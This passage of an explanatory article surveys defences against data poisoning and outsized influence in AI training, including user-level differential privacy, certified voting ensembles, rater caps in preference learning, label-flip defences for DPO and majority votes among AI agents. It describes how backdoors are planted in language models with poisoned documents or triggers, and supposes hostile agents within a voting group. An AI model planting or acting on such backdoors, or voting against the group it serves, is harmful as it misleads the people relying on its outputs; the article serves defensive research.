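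*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that a model may still memorise something that appears in many of one user's records, such as a bank account number.

User-level differential privacy treats the user as the unit, so its definition compares datasets that differ in everything one user contributed. A developer can achieve this by keeping at most k records from each user and adding enough noise to hide all k. Keeping more records gives the model more varied text to learn from but requires more noise. Chua and colleagues got their best results for this method with 5 emails per sender at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 8.

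A more direct method is to clip by user. At each step, the software draws a batch of users, averages the gradients of a few records from each user, and clips each user's average to length C. A sender with 5,049 emails then has the same limit as a sender with one.

Clipping by user worked slightly better in most of Chua and colleagues' tests. At ε = 1, the model's perplexity on Enron emails (lower means better predictions) was 33.4, compared with 33.5 when they limited the number of records. Both results were far worse than the 18.6 without privacy. Working independently with a larger model and different data, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues also found that clipping by user usually performed better (*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, 2024).

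Chua and colleagues also examined a more advanced method that discards outlying users and adds less noise when the remaining users' gradients are close together. In most settings, it would have reduced the noise only if those gradients were within about C/10 of each other. In the real data they were about C apart, so the method had no advantage. Honest users write about different things, which makes it hard to tighten the cap without losing what they contribute.

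User-level protection also requires the developer to know who the users are. Chua and colleagues' other dataset, a collection of book summaries, had no author names, so they treated each book as a user. Even with names, ownership can be unclear. For example, *How to DP-fy Your Data* distinguishes assigning an email only to its sender from assigning it to several people. Text from the open web often has no reliable author label.

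### Tracking every model an attacker could produce

Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) follows one training run and computes a range that contains every set of parameters an attacker with a given budget could have produced. Differential privacy, by contrast, sets its limit without examining any particular run. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of AGT, which the 2025 paper extends. AGT doesn't need noise, and it produces certificates instead of limits on probabilities.

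AGT tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each parameter, starting with both at the parameter's initial value. At each step, it calculates how much every example's gradient could vary if the parameters lay anywhere within their current ranges. It then widens the ranges to allow for an attacker who controls the n examples in the batch that could do the most damage. After training, it checks individual answers. If the lowest possible score for a classifier's chosen answer is above the highest possible score for every alternative, no attack within the budget could have changed that answer.

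AGT needs clipping when an attacker can add any example, because otherwise a single gradient could be arbitrarily large. Suppose a batch has 100 examples, the learning rate is 0.1, and the software clips every number in each gradient to between −1 and 1. Replacing two examples can then shift a parameter by at most 0.1 × 4/100, or 0.004, in the first step. In later steps, the gradients of the unaltered examples become uncertain too, because they depend on parameters that the attacker may have changed. AGT includes this effect in its ranges, whereas DP-SGD hides it with noise.

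In the 2025 paper's simplest test, the researchers trained a model with 10 parameters on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label. An exact version of AGT found the true range of each parameter, and the researchers confirmed this by trying every possible flip. The exact version took 54 minutes. An approximate version took about two seconds but gave ranges 22 times as wide in total. All the larger tests used the approximate version.

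One of these involved retinal scans. The researchers first trained a small image classifier without the rarest disease in the dataset, then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. The certified accuracy, meaning the lowest accuracy that any attack within the budget could cause, stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 scans in each batch had wrong labels. When the attacker could slightly alter images instead of changing labels, the limit was about 500 scans.

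Certificates against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker can also make tiny changes to the images at the time of use, were much weaker. Certified accuracy was below 50% even with no poisoned training data.

The team also obtained limits on prediction error for household electricity use and for a self-driving car's steering angle. In the electricity test, the limit remained informative even when the attacker could slightly change every training example.

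The budget n applies to each batch, so a budget of 600 covers an attacker who poisons 600 examples in every batch. But the certificates apply only if the attack doesn't change the order of the data, the initial parameters or settings such as the learning rate.

AGT is still far from working for language models. The ranges widen as a model gains layers or neurons, and useful certificates often require larger batches and fewer passes through the data than usual. In the scan and driving tests, the researchers fine-tuned only the final layers. The fast version also gives weak results when a model has many possible answers. A language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary (about 256,000 entries for VaultGemma).

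Even on small problems, other methods can give stronger guarantees than AGT. In a test on handwritten digits where the attacker could change labels, a vote among 3,000 separately trained models did so at every attack size, but it took about 20 hours to compute, compared with a few seconds for AGT.

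## Can models trained on separate data outvote a poisoned one?

A developer can train many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, instead of clipping each example's effect on a single model. A poisoned example reaches only one model, which the others can outvote. This method gives an exact certificate for each answer, and each extra poisoned example weakens that certificate by a fixed amount rather than exponentially. But each model has less training data, and an author with many documents can still reach many models.

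### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed the method, called DPA for short, for classifiers, which choose an answer from a fixed list. It works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups, called shards, using a hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns the example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
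2. Train one model on each shard.
3. Give each new input to all k models, count each model's answer as one vote, and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend on the example alone. If the software assigned examples to shards in turn, an attacker who inserted one at the front would move every later example to a different shard and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so the software sorts each shard's examples and fixes the random numbers used in training. Adding or removing one example then changes only one shard, and the other k − 1 models are identical to what they would have been. Within the affected model, a small early change can still grow over later training steps, but it can't spread to the others.

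Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version may join another.

### Half the gap

Suppose the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂. The most damage one example can do is turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After r changes, the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2r. The winner keeps its place if this number is above zero, or if it equals zero and the tie-breaking rule favours the winner. The certificate is therefore

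r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the winner takes ties and 1 if the runner-up does. With more than two answers, the software calculates r for each rival and keeps the lowest value.

For example, if 50 models vote 30 to 20, five poisoned examples can at worst produce a 25–25 tie. The original winner still wins if the tie-breaking rule favors it; otherwise, the result is safe against only four poisoned examples. Six could reverse the result under either rule. The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model, so it holds however sophisticated the attack is.

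One example can change an answer's share of the votes by at most 1/50, and F colluding examples can change it by at most F/50. But the final answer can still flip when the vote is close. A 26–24 result is certified against at most one poisoned example, so, as with the median, the protection is weakest where the models disagree.

With k models, no certificate can exceed k/2 poisoned documents, and reaching that limit requires every model to agree. Guaranteeing resistance to the 250 documents added in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments would therefore take at least 500 models voting unanimously.

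### Certified results since 2020

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on three sets of small images. The last column of the table shows how many examples an attacker could add or remove while at least half of the test images remained correctly classified and certified.

| Training data | Shards | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
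| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photos of objects | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy enough to recognize that models trained on about 20 images each still voted correctly 93% of the time. On the harder tasks, adding shards reduced both accuracy and the number of changes the vote could withstand, because each model had too little data.

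Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, a later method that gives stronger guarantees from the same data. It trains d times as many models, cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to d models, so one example still affects the same share of the votes. The certificate improves because it accounts for how those d models actually vote. Some may already vote for the attacker's answer, so controlling them gains the attacker nothing. On CIFAR-10, with 1,600 models instead of 50, the share of images certified against 10 changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%.

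A plain vote also ignores how the models scored the answers they didn't choose. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between the top two answers. Suppose 20 of 50 models label a photo as a cat, 14 as a dog and 16 as various other animals. The gap of 6 gives a certificate of at most 3. In the run-off, the other 16 models vote for whichever of cat and dog they scored higher. If 12 vote for cat, it wins 32 to 18, and that round can withstand up to 7 changed votes. An attacker could instead try to eliminate cat in the first round or replace dog with a stronger rival, so the certificate has to cover both rounds.

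When it averaged the scores of 32 models per shard, the run-off method certified 61.5% of CIFAR-10 images against 10 changes and 47.6% against 20. Finite Aggregation certified 19.9% against 20 changes. Most of this gain came from the averaging, since the run-off itself added at most 3.7 percentage points.

All these certificates assume that one bad example is enough to control a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model's vote. When the individual models were robust, splitting the data into a few shards gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into very many. The method applies only to very wide neural networks and to attacks that change labels. Abstract Gradient Training might provide similar calculations for other models, and Sosnin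 and colleagues suggest combining it with voting.

### The cost of splitting the data

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measured how much accuracy the voting defense loses on a larger task, sorting 1.28 million small photos into 1,000 categories. A single model was right 52.5% of the time. A vote among 16 models, each trained on about 80,000 photos, was right 18.3% of the time.

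Training the 16 models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large one, because models trained on less data can be smaller. Classifying 50,000 photos was slower, taking between 78 and 119 seconds depending on how many the software processed at once, compared with about 14 seconds for the single model.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest workable number of shards by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples one model needs to be accurate. A better voting rule may not raise this limit much. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient training method is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

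### Voting on text

Ghitu and Wicker applied the method to language models in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026). In one test, they split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. By voting, the models chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the original model. In the median case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to make the system produce a different valid tool call. The maximum possible was 250, so nearly all the models must have agreed, though that doesn't mean they were right.

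Each answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the 500 copies in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

Ghitu and Wicker sharded only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could affect every vote. Sharding the pretraining data would avoid this but leave much less text for each model. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data into 500 shards would leave 520 million tokens per shard, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

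Tool calls suit voting because the models choose from a list of valid calls. In ordinary prose, two models can give the same advice in different words, which splits their votes. Ghitu and Wicker therefore had the models vote on one token at a time, with every model continuing from the winning token. If an attack changes one token, everything after it may change too, so the certificate for a passage is only as strong as the weakest certificate among its tokens.

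The experiment used human preference data split into 20 shards and models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Under a plain vote, an attacker who made one change to the data could not alter roughly the first six tokens of an average answer. With nine changes, this protection fell to half a token or less. A run-off vote raised these figures to about eight tokens for one change and about one token for nine.

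This standard is stricter than necessary, because it counts a harmless rewording as a failure. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many votes an attacker would have to change to produce one particular harmful answer. Suppose 50 models split 30 to 20 between two safe answers and none gives the harmful one. If an attacker switches 16 votes to the harmful answer, the two safe answers still share 34, so one of them has at least 17 and wins. The harmful answer therefore needs at least 17 changed votes, whereas six are enough to replace one safe answer with the other. But this certificate covers only the exact wording the developer specified, and an attacker could aim for a paraphrase.

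### Fewer poisoned examples per model

Voting often works against attacks far larger than its certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of their preference data so that a trigger would make the model mention a chosen subject. In one test, this raised mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points in a single model but by only 5.7 points when 20 models voted.

Splitting the data leaves each model with fewer poisoned examples, even though their share stays the same. Wang and Feizi put a one-pixel trigger in 3,843 training photos. The attack succeeded 80.9% of the time against one model and 2.1% of the time against 16 models, each of which had seen about 240 of the altered photos. The certificate could have covered at most eight changes. But with a much larger trigger in the same number of photos, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against both the single model and the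 group of 16.

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors depend on the number of poisoned documents, which suggests that splitting the training data could help language models too. Spreading 250 poisoned documents over ten shards would leave about 25 in each, and even 100 were too few in their experiments. If each model needed 250, an attacker would have to supply about 2,500 to poison all ten. An attacker who could predict the hash might target only six shards, a majority, which would take 1,500. Wang and Feizi propose a hash with randomly chosen weights, which makes a document's shard harder to predict. These estimates assume that the threshold stays the same for models trained on less data, and they are not certificates.

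### Rare facts

Like clipping, voting suppresses rare facts along with planted falsehoods. Suppose ten documents contain a correct but little-known fact and the developer uses 50 shards. At most ten models can learn it. If the other 40 all give the same common but wrong answer, the correct one loses 40 to 10. It might win if those 40 models gave many different answers, but a widespread misconception would lead them to give the same one.

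When a hash spreads documents at random, some land in the same shard, so it takes about 36 documents on average for a fact to reach a majority of the 50 shards. Even then, each of those models has to learn it from only one or two documents.

The same limit applies to new information. If 500 models give the same outdated answer, 249 accurate new documents can't change the result of the vote, even if every model is retrained on its updated shard, because too few shards contain the correction.

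### Sharding by author

DPA limits each example to one vote, but it doesn't limit each author. With 50 models, an author with 250 documents could reach every shard and overturn a 30–20 vote. A developer could instead assign documents to shards by hashing the author's name or account. All 250 documents would then land in one shard, and the certificate would count authors rather than documents. The 30–20 result would survive four or five dishonest authors, however much each had written.

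This requires an author label that the attacker can't choose freely, since fake accounts would give the attacker extra votes again. The label also has to stay fixed when other data change. If software guessed authorship by grouping similar documents, one new document could merge two groups and move thousands of examples to another shard, which would invalidate the proof.

Authors also differ greatly in how much they write. With 50 shards, the busiest sender in the Enron emails would fill more than an average shard, leaving less training data for the other models. Only one model would learn anything that only this sender knew, so that information would influence only one vote.

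Websites are easier to identify than authors because every page has an address. However, sharding by site would confine a large encyclopedia to one model. An attacker could also register many sites or post comments on other people's sites, as in the attack that Graf and colleagues simulated.

Another option is to shard by time, which requires reliable dates instead of identities. Wang and Feizi's Temporal Aggregation trains each model on data collected during a different period. An attacker who is active for one month can then affect only the models trained on that month's data, no matter how many accounts or sites the attacker uses. But if a fact became known only last month, models trained on earlier data can outvote the models that learned it.

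## How can one rater's weight in preference learning be limited?

Web text rarely has reliable author labels, but in preference learning, developers usually know which rater or account supplied each judgement, so they could cap each rater's influence. Standard training ignores this information. Some methods that use it remove a rater's reason to lie but don't limit the rater's influence, while others limit the influence but leave the reason to lie.

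### How comparisons become a reward

A rater usually sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Most methods interpret these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a number called its reward. If answer A has reward r_A and answer B has reward r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Software searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards, a process known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

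Standard RLHF pools everyone's choices, so a rater who contributes more comparisons has more influence. Suppose nine raters each prefer A to B 40% of the time and a tenth always picks A. If each makes ten comparisons, A wins 46% of them and gets a slightly lower reward than B. If the tenth rater makes 90 comparisons instead, A wins 70% and its reward is 0.85 higher than B's.

A rater who chooses between two options can still be extreme by always choosing the same way, even though they can't enter a score of 1,000. If only one person compares A with B and picks A every time, raising A's reward further above B's always fits the data better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Developers have to penalise large rewards to keep it finite.

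*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Pooled RLHF then affects people's welfare exactly as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery picks a rater with probability proportional to the number of labels they gave on that question, and follows that rater's choice. A developer could therefore limit each rater's influence by giving less weight to the labels of prolific raters. In the example, giving each of the tenth rater's 90 labels a weight of one ninth brings A back to 46%. But if only one person has rated a question, that person still has all the weight on it.

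A few votes can change a ranking even in a large dataset. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by applying the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. When they removed the most influential 0.003% of the votes and recalculated the ranking, the top model changed. In a dataset of 50,000 votes, that would be one or two votes. Outsiders can't test a per-person cap on these data because, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), the released votes don't identify the voter and one person may have cast several.

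### A lie about a feature nobody cares about

A developer who knows the raters' identities can estimate each person's preferences separately, add them up and train the model to maximise the total. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one dishonest rater can ruin the result.

Here is their example with numbers filled in. Ten raters care only about clarity, and each gives it a weight of 1. An eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand, also with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about emoji. The model can answer in one of two styles:

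| | Clarity | Brand mentions | Emoji | Total from honest reports | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Style B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 9.95 |

The eleventh rater pretends to care only about emoji, with a weight of 10. This makes Style B the winner, which gains the liar 0.1 but lowers the raters' true total welfare from 9.9 to 0.1. To fake such a strong preference, the rater only has to pick the answer with more emoji almost every time. When two answers are one unit apart on a feature, a rater with a weight of 1 chooses the higher one 73% of the time, and a rater with a weight of 10 chooses it more than 99.99% of the time.

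This method already caps weights at 10, but the honest raters use a weight of only 1 while the liar uses the full 10. A cap of 1 would have defeated this lie, but it would also have shrunk any honest preference above 1.

Maximising the worst-off rater's welfare instead of total welfare doesn't solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which a rater gains by pretending that a tolerable answer is worthless.

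### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A strategyproof method, under which nobody can gain by misreporting, would prevent such lies. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method loses at least (k − 1)/k of the achievable welfare in the worst case, which is 90% for ten raters. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the loss remains even with exact knowledge of everyone's reported preferences.

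The proof relies on a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. It applies to voting rules that involve no chance and allow at least three candidates to win. The only such rule under which nobody ever gains by lying is a dictatorship, where one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn a training method into a voting rule as follows:

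1. Treat each candidate in an election as a possible answer with a feature of its own.
2. Turn each voter into a rater who values the favourite at 1, the second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0.
3. Run the training method and elect the candidate whose answer it selects.

If the training method is strategyproof, the voting rule is too. The voting rule must therefore be a dictatorship or allow at most two of the candidates to ever win. Suppose the dictator's favourite is the last choice of the nine other raters, while the dictator's second choice is their favourite. The dictatorship produces a total welfare of about 1, when the dictator's second choice would have produced nearly 10. A method limited to two answers does badly whenever everyone dislikes both.

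Following a randomly chosen rater doesn't avoid the loss in total value. Suppose ten raters each value a different favourite at 1, the same second choice at almost 1, and everything else at about 0. The chosen rater's favourite has a total value of about 1. The shared second choice has a total of almost 10, but it is never chosen because it is nobody's favourite.

### The median of separate estimates

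The theorem applies when raters may have any preferences and the possible answers can be anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the possibilities and propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Work out a range around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater is reporting.
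3. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing every rater's weight to lie anywhere in its range.
4. Choose the model behaviour with the best guaranteed result, judged by the least favourable of these medians.

In the emoji example, the median weight on emoji is 0 whatever the eleventh rater reports, so the lie fails.

The proof requires that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The model can then maximize a feature if its median weight is positive and minimize it if the median is negative. Only the sign of the median matters, so a rater who wants more clarity gains nothing by reporting 10 instead of 1. But real features often occur together. A more thorough answer is usually longer, for example, so a rater who wants thoroughness but dislikes length may still benefit from misreporting their weights.

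Estimation errors also make the protection approximate. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is, with high probability and leaving out logarithms, proportional to

κ√(d/n),

where κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the possible gain.

If everyone is honest, the welfare lost is at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a similar coverage factor. As more raters join, the first term shrinks but the second grows. To keep the second term steady when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold.

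The proof of the first part of the bound also relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as raters join. This happens if opinions are spread symmetrically, but it may not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it +1. The average is +0.34, but the median stays near −0.1 however many raters take part.

### Honest reports can still have too much influence

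Removing the incentive to lie does not cap a rater's influence. A dictatorship is strategyproof, yet one rater decides everything. A clipped mean limits each rater's effect but rewards exaggeration. The median of estimates has the usual weakness of a median, which is that one additional honest report can move a feature from one end of its range to the other when raters are evenly split.

An attacker who sincerely wants a model to promote a scam can say so without lying, and a strategyproof method will count that preference like any other. Strategyproofness also covers only a rater who misreports alone, so a group could still gain by misreporting together.

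A system can limit each rater's influence and remove any reason to lie by holding a lottery, in which it picks one rater at random for each question and follows that person's view. With 1,000 raters, each can change the probability of any answer by at most 0.1 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single trained model can match this lottery's average effect on every rater, or come as close as the developer likes. The drawback is that widely acceptable compromises can lose.

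When raters are perfectly consistent, pooled RLHF behaves like such a lottery and is strategyproof in their analysis. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier research that found the opposite, that raters could gain by misreporting because pooling works like a Borda count, an election that scores candidates by how many rivals they beat. The results probably differ because Wojtowicz and colleagues let the model choose between answers at random, with probabilities that follow the votes. If a model always gives the top-scoring answer, a rater can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

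### A cap that works when few people rate

The median performs worst where ratings are scarce. Many items on a large platform have no honest ratings, so a single malicious score would be the median. Allouah and colleagues address this case by requiring Lipschitz resilience, which limits each rater's influence to a bound L however few people vote.

Their quadratically regularised median meets this requirement. For scores θ₁ to θₙ, it returns the number z that minimises

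z²/(2L) + |z − θ₁| + … + |z − θₙ|.

Without the first term, this is the ordinary median. The first term acts like a spring, pulling the result towards 0 with a force of z/L. Each rater pulls the result towards their own score with a force of 1, no matter how far away that score is. Adding one rater can therefore move the result by at most L.

Suppose L = 0.5 and all n raters give an item 10. The forces balance when z/0.5 = n, so the result is 0.5n, up to a maximum of 10. The table shows this case and one in which 20 more people give the item 0.

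| Raters giving 10 | Result with no other ratings | Result when 20 others give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 10 | 5 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |

The first rater moves the result from 0 to 0.5 and is guaranteed to move it no further, even by entering 1,000. This limit also slows down honest ratings. An item that deserves a 10 needs 20 honest raters to get there, and after the first five it has only 2.5. One person with 20 accounts can likewise give an unrated item a perfect score, but if 20 honest people have already given it 0, the attacker needs 40 accounts. With an ordinary median, the score would jump from 0 to 10 as soon as the attacker had more than 20.

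On this scale, 0 is the worst possible score, so good items with few ratings look bad. If 0 meant "average", they would look average until enough people had rated them.

Allouah and colleagues also designed a mean with the same guarantee. It clips scores to a range around a regularised median. The range is narrow when few people rate, which keeps a lone rater's effect small, and widens as more join. Once there are enough raters, the range covers all honest scores and the result is the ordinary mean. With L = 0.5 and scores between −10 and 10, this takes 160 raters.

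### From Mehestan to Tournesol

Raters also use scales differently. A harsh rater's 6 may mean the same as a generous rater's 9, and the average can then depend on who happened to rate an item. Allouah and colleagues' full algorithm, Mehestan, corrects for this in four steps:

1. Rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Compare raters on items they have both scored, and stretch or shrink each rater's scale to match the others.
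3. Shift each rater's scores up or down in the same way.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each item with the regularised median.

A dishonest rater could distort other people's scales in steps 2 and 3, so both steps use the capped mean. Because influence adds up across steps, each step uses a limit of L/7 to keep the total within L.

The proof can require many raters. If the true scores of four items are −2, −1, 1 and 2, Mehestan is guaranteed to recover a view everyone shares only if at least 128/L people rate each item, or 1,280 at L = 0.1. In simulations with 150 voters and 300 items, it did well with far fewer. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when there were no attackers and improved it when there were attackers.

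Tournesol, a website where people compare YouTube videos to decide which ones deserve wider recommendation, has used an adapted version since September 2023. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software behind the site. By then, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Each video had appeared in about 11 comparisons on average, so ratings are as scarce as expected from the theory.

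Solidago also tries to limit how much voting power one person can gain from fake accounts. Users earn trust through an email address that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as one from the World Health Organization, or through other users who vouch for them. A person's vouches can add at most four times that person's own trust to the total, however many accounts they vouch for.

Untrusted accounts still get a small vote, but their combined weight on each video is capped at 2 plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If 30 fully trusted users have publicly rated a video, 1,000 fake accounts share a weight of 5. Solidago then combines the scores with L = 0.1, so the fake accounts can move the result by at most 0.5 in this step, compared with 100 if each had a full vote.

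Solidago converts results to a displayed scale from −100 to 100, on which a shift of 0.5 from the middle is about 45 points. One fully trusted user can still move a video by about 10 points, which is noticeable.

The proof of this limit covers only the step that combines the scores. To save computing time, Solidago sets everyone's scale by comparison with 100 very active users. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods that rely on a selected reference group usually lose Lipschitz resilience, because the result can jump when the group changes. One person's influence over the whole process may therefore exceed 0.1.

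### Limits on the number of corrupted labels

Other methods assume that some labels are wrong and correct for them without tracking who supplied them. The simplest assume a known error rate. If 20% of labels are flipped at random and response A wins 62% of the recorded comparisons, its true win rate p satisfies 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.62, so p is 70%. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists this approach alongside others that add noise to the rewards or train for the worst case among all datasets similar to the one collected.

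*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) goes further and learns which comparisons are more likely to be mislabeled. With enough data, and if errors follow the assumed pattern, training on the flawed labels produces the same model as training on clean ones. But an attacker has no reason to follow that pattern, and could flip every label on one topic and none elsewhere. This could produce the same overall error rate, and the simple correction would then give the wrong answer on that topic.

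Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study attacks on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The attacker can flip any K labels. For a simple type of model, they can calculate before training starts how much flipping each label would affect it. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. The attacker can still flip K of the remaining labels, but each flip has less effect.

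They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the damage by how far each model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference. When the attacker flipped the most influential labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.155 and Trim-K 0.018. A version that gives influential comparisons less weight instead of removing them scored 0.064.

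The benefit was much smaller when the attacker chose labels to steer the model towards a particular target. Trim-K combined with a penalty on large changes scored 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. When attacks were smaller, discarding honest data sometimes did more harm than the attack.

Trimming works only if some comparisons matter much more than others. If all had the same effect, flipping 30% of them could shift the average push in ordinary DPO by at most 0.3 of one comparison's maximum, while the proven limit for Trim-K would be 1.03. The developer must also choose K in advance. If K is too low, the guarantee does not apply, and if it is too high, Trim-K discards more honest data than necessary.

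These methods work without identifying the raters, so they are useful for anonymous votes. But a budget of 48,000 flipped labels covers one rater who flips 48,000 labels just as it covers 48,000 raters who flip one each. A limit of 100 labels per rater would connect the two kinds of guarantee, because it would then take 480 dishonest raters to use up the budget. A per-rater cap also has no sudden breaking point, since at L = 0.1 the 481st dishonest rater adds at most another 0.1.

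User-level differential privacy offers another kind of limit per rater. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, first examine the standard way to protect single labels, which is to flip each one with a set probability. At ε = 1, this leaves a label correct 73% of the time. To give the same protection to someone with 100 labels, the software has to flip labels so often that each is correct only 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance. Under this method, the estimation error grows as each rater supplies more labels.

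Their alternative resembles the advanced method that Chua and colleagues examined, which discards outlying users so that it needs less noise. As a result, its error falls when each rater provides more labels. The alternative performed better than other user-level methods on sentiment and summarisation tasks, although Chua and colleagues had found no advantage for the advanced method in their own data. The gap between the alternative's proven error and the lowest error any such method could achieve grows with the number of features.

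### Honest minorities far from the median

Rules that limit attackers can also ignore sincere minorities, because a rater with an unusual view can look just like an attacker. If 60 of 100 raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40 give it +1, a median rule lowers the feature, even though raising it by one unit would benefit the minority by 40 in total and harm the majority by 6. The regularised median can ignore a minority too. If 30 people give an item 0 and 10 give it 10, the regularised median is 0, whereas the clipped mean is 2.5.

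A lottery would select a 40% minority's preference 40% of the time, but it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its welfare loss has no upper limit when a small group cares strongly about something that most people mildly oppose. Such cases may be uncommon. In data on kidney allocation, food donations, driverless-car dilemmas and language model answers, the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare.

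Tournesol protects some minorities by aiming for the 20th percentile of a video's scores instead of the median. A video therefore does well only if most groups approve of it, which is similar to the idea behind X's Community Notes. This helps people who object to a video but not those who value one that others dislike. It also makes sabotage easier, because an attacker with little more than a fifth of the voting weight can keep a widely rated video's score down.

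A developer can also set a floor, a minimum level of welfare for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In their data from 2,387 raters of language model answers, the pooled method left some people worse off than random answers would have. A floor prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because of a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

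Such a floor partly undoes a cap because it lets a few people change the result much more than others can. It also relies on self-reports, so colluders could gain the extra weight by falsely claiming that an answer severely harms them.

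## Does one vote per agent protect a group of AI agents?

Developers sometimes put the same question to several AI agents and take the most common answer. If each agent has one vote, a faulty or hostile agent directly controls only one vote. But agents that talk before voting can change one another's votes, and agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a majority vote is safe

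Suppose n agents vote between two answers and an attacker controls F of them. If every honest agent votes for the right answer, it wins as long as F is less than half of n, so a group of seven still gets the right answer when the attacker controls three.

But honest agents also make mistakes, and a mistaken vote counts as much as an attacker's. If e honest agents are wrong, the vote is safe only when F + e is less than half of n. The table shows the effect for seven agents when each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the attackers always vote for the wrong answer.

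| Attackers among the seven | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% |
| 1 | 90.1% |
| 2 | 73.7% |
| 3 | 41.0% |

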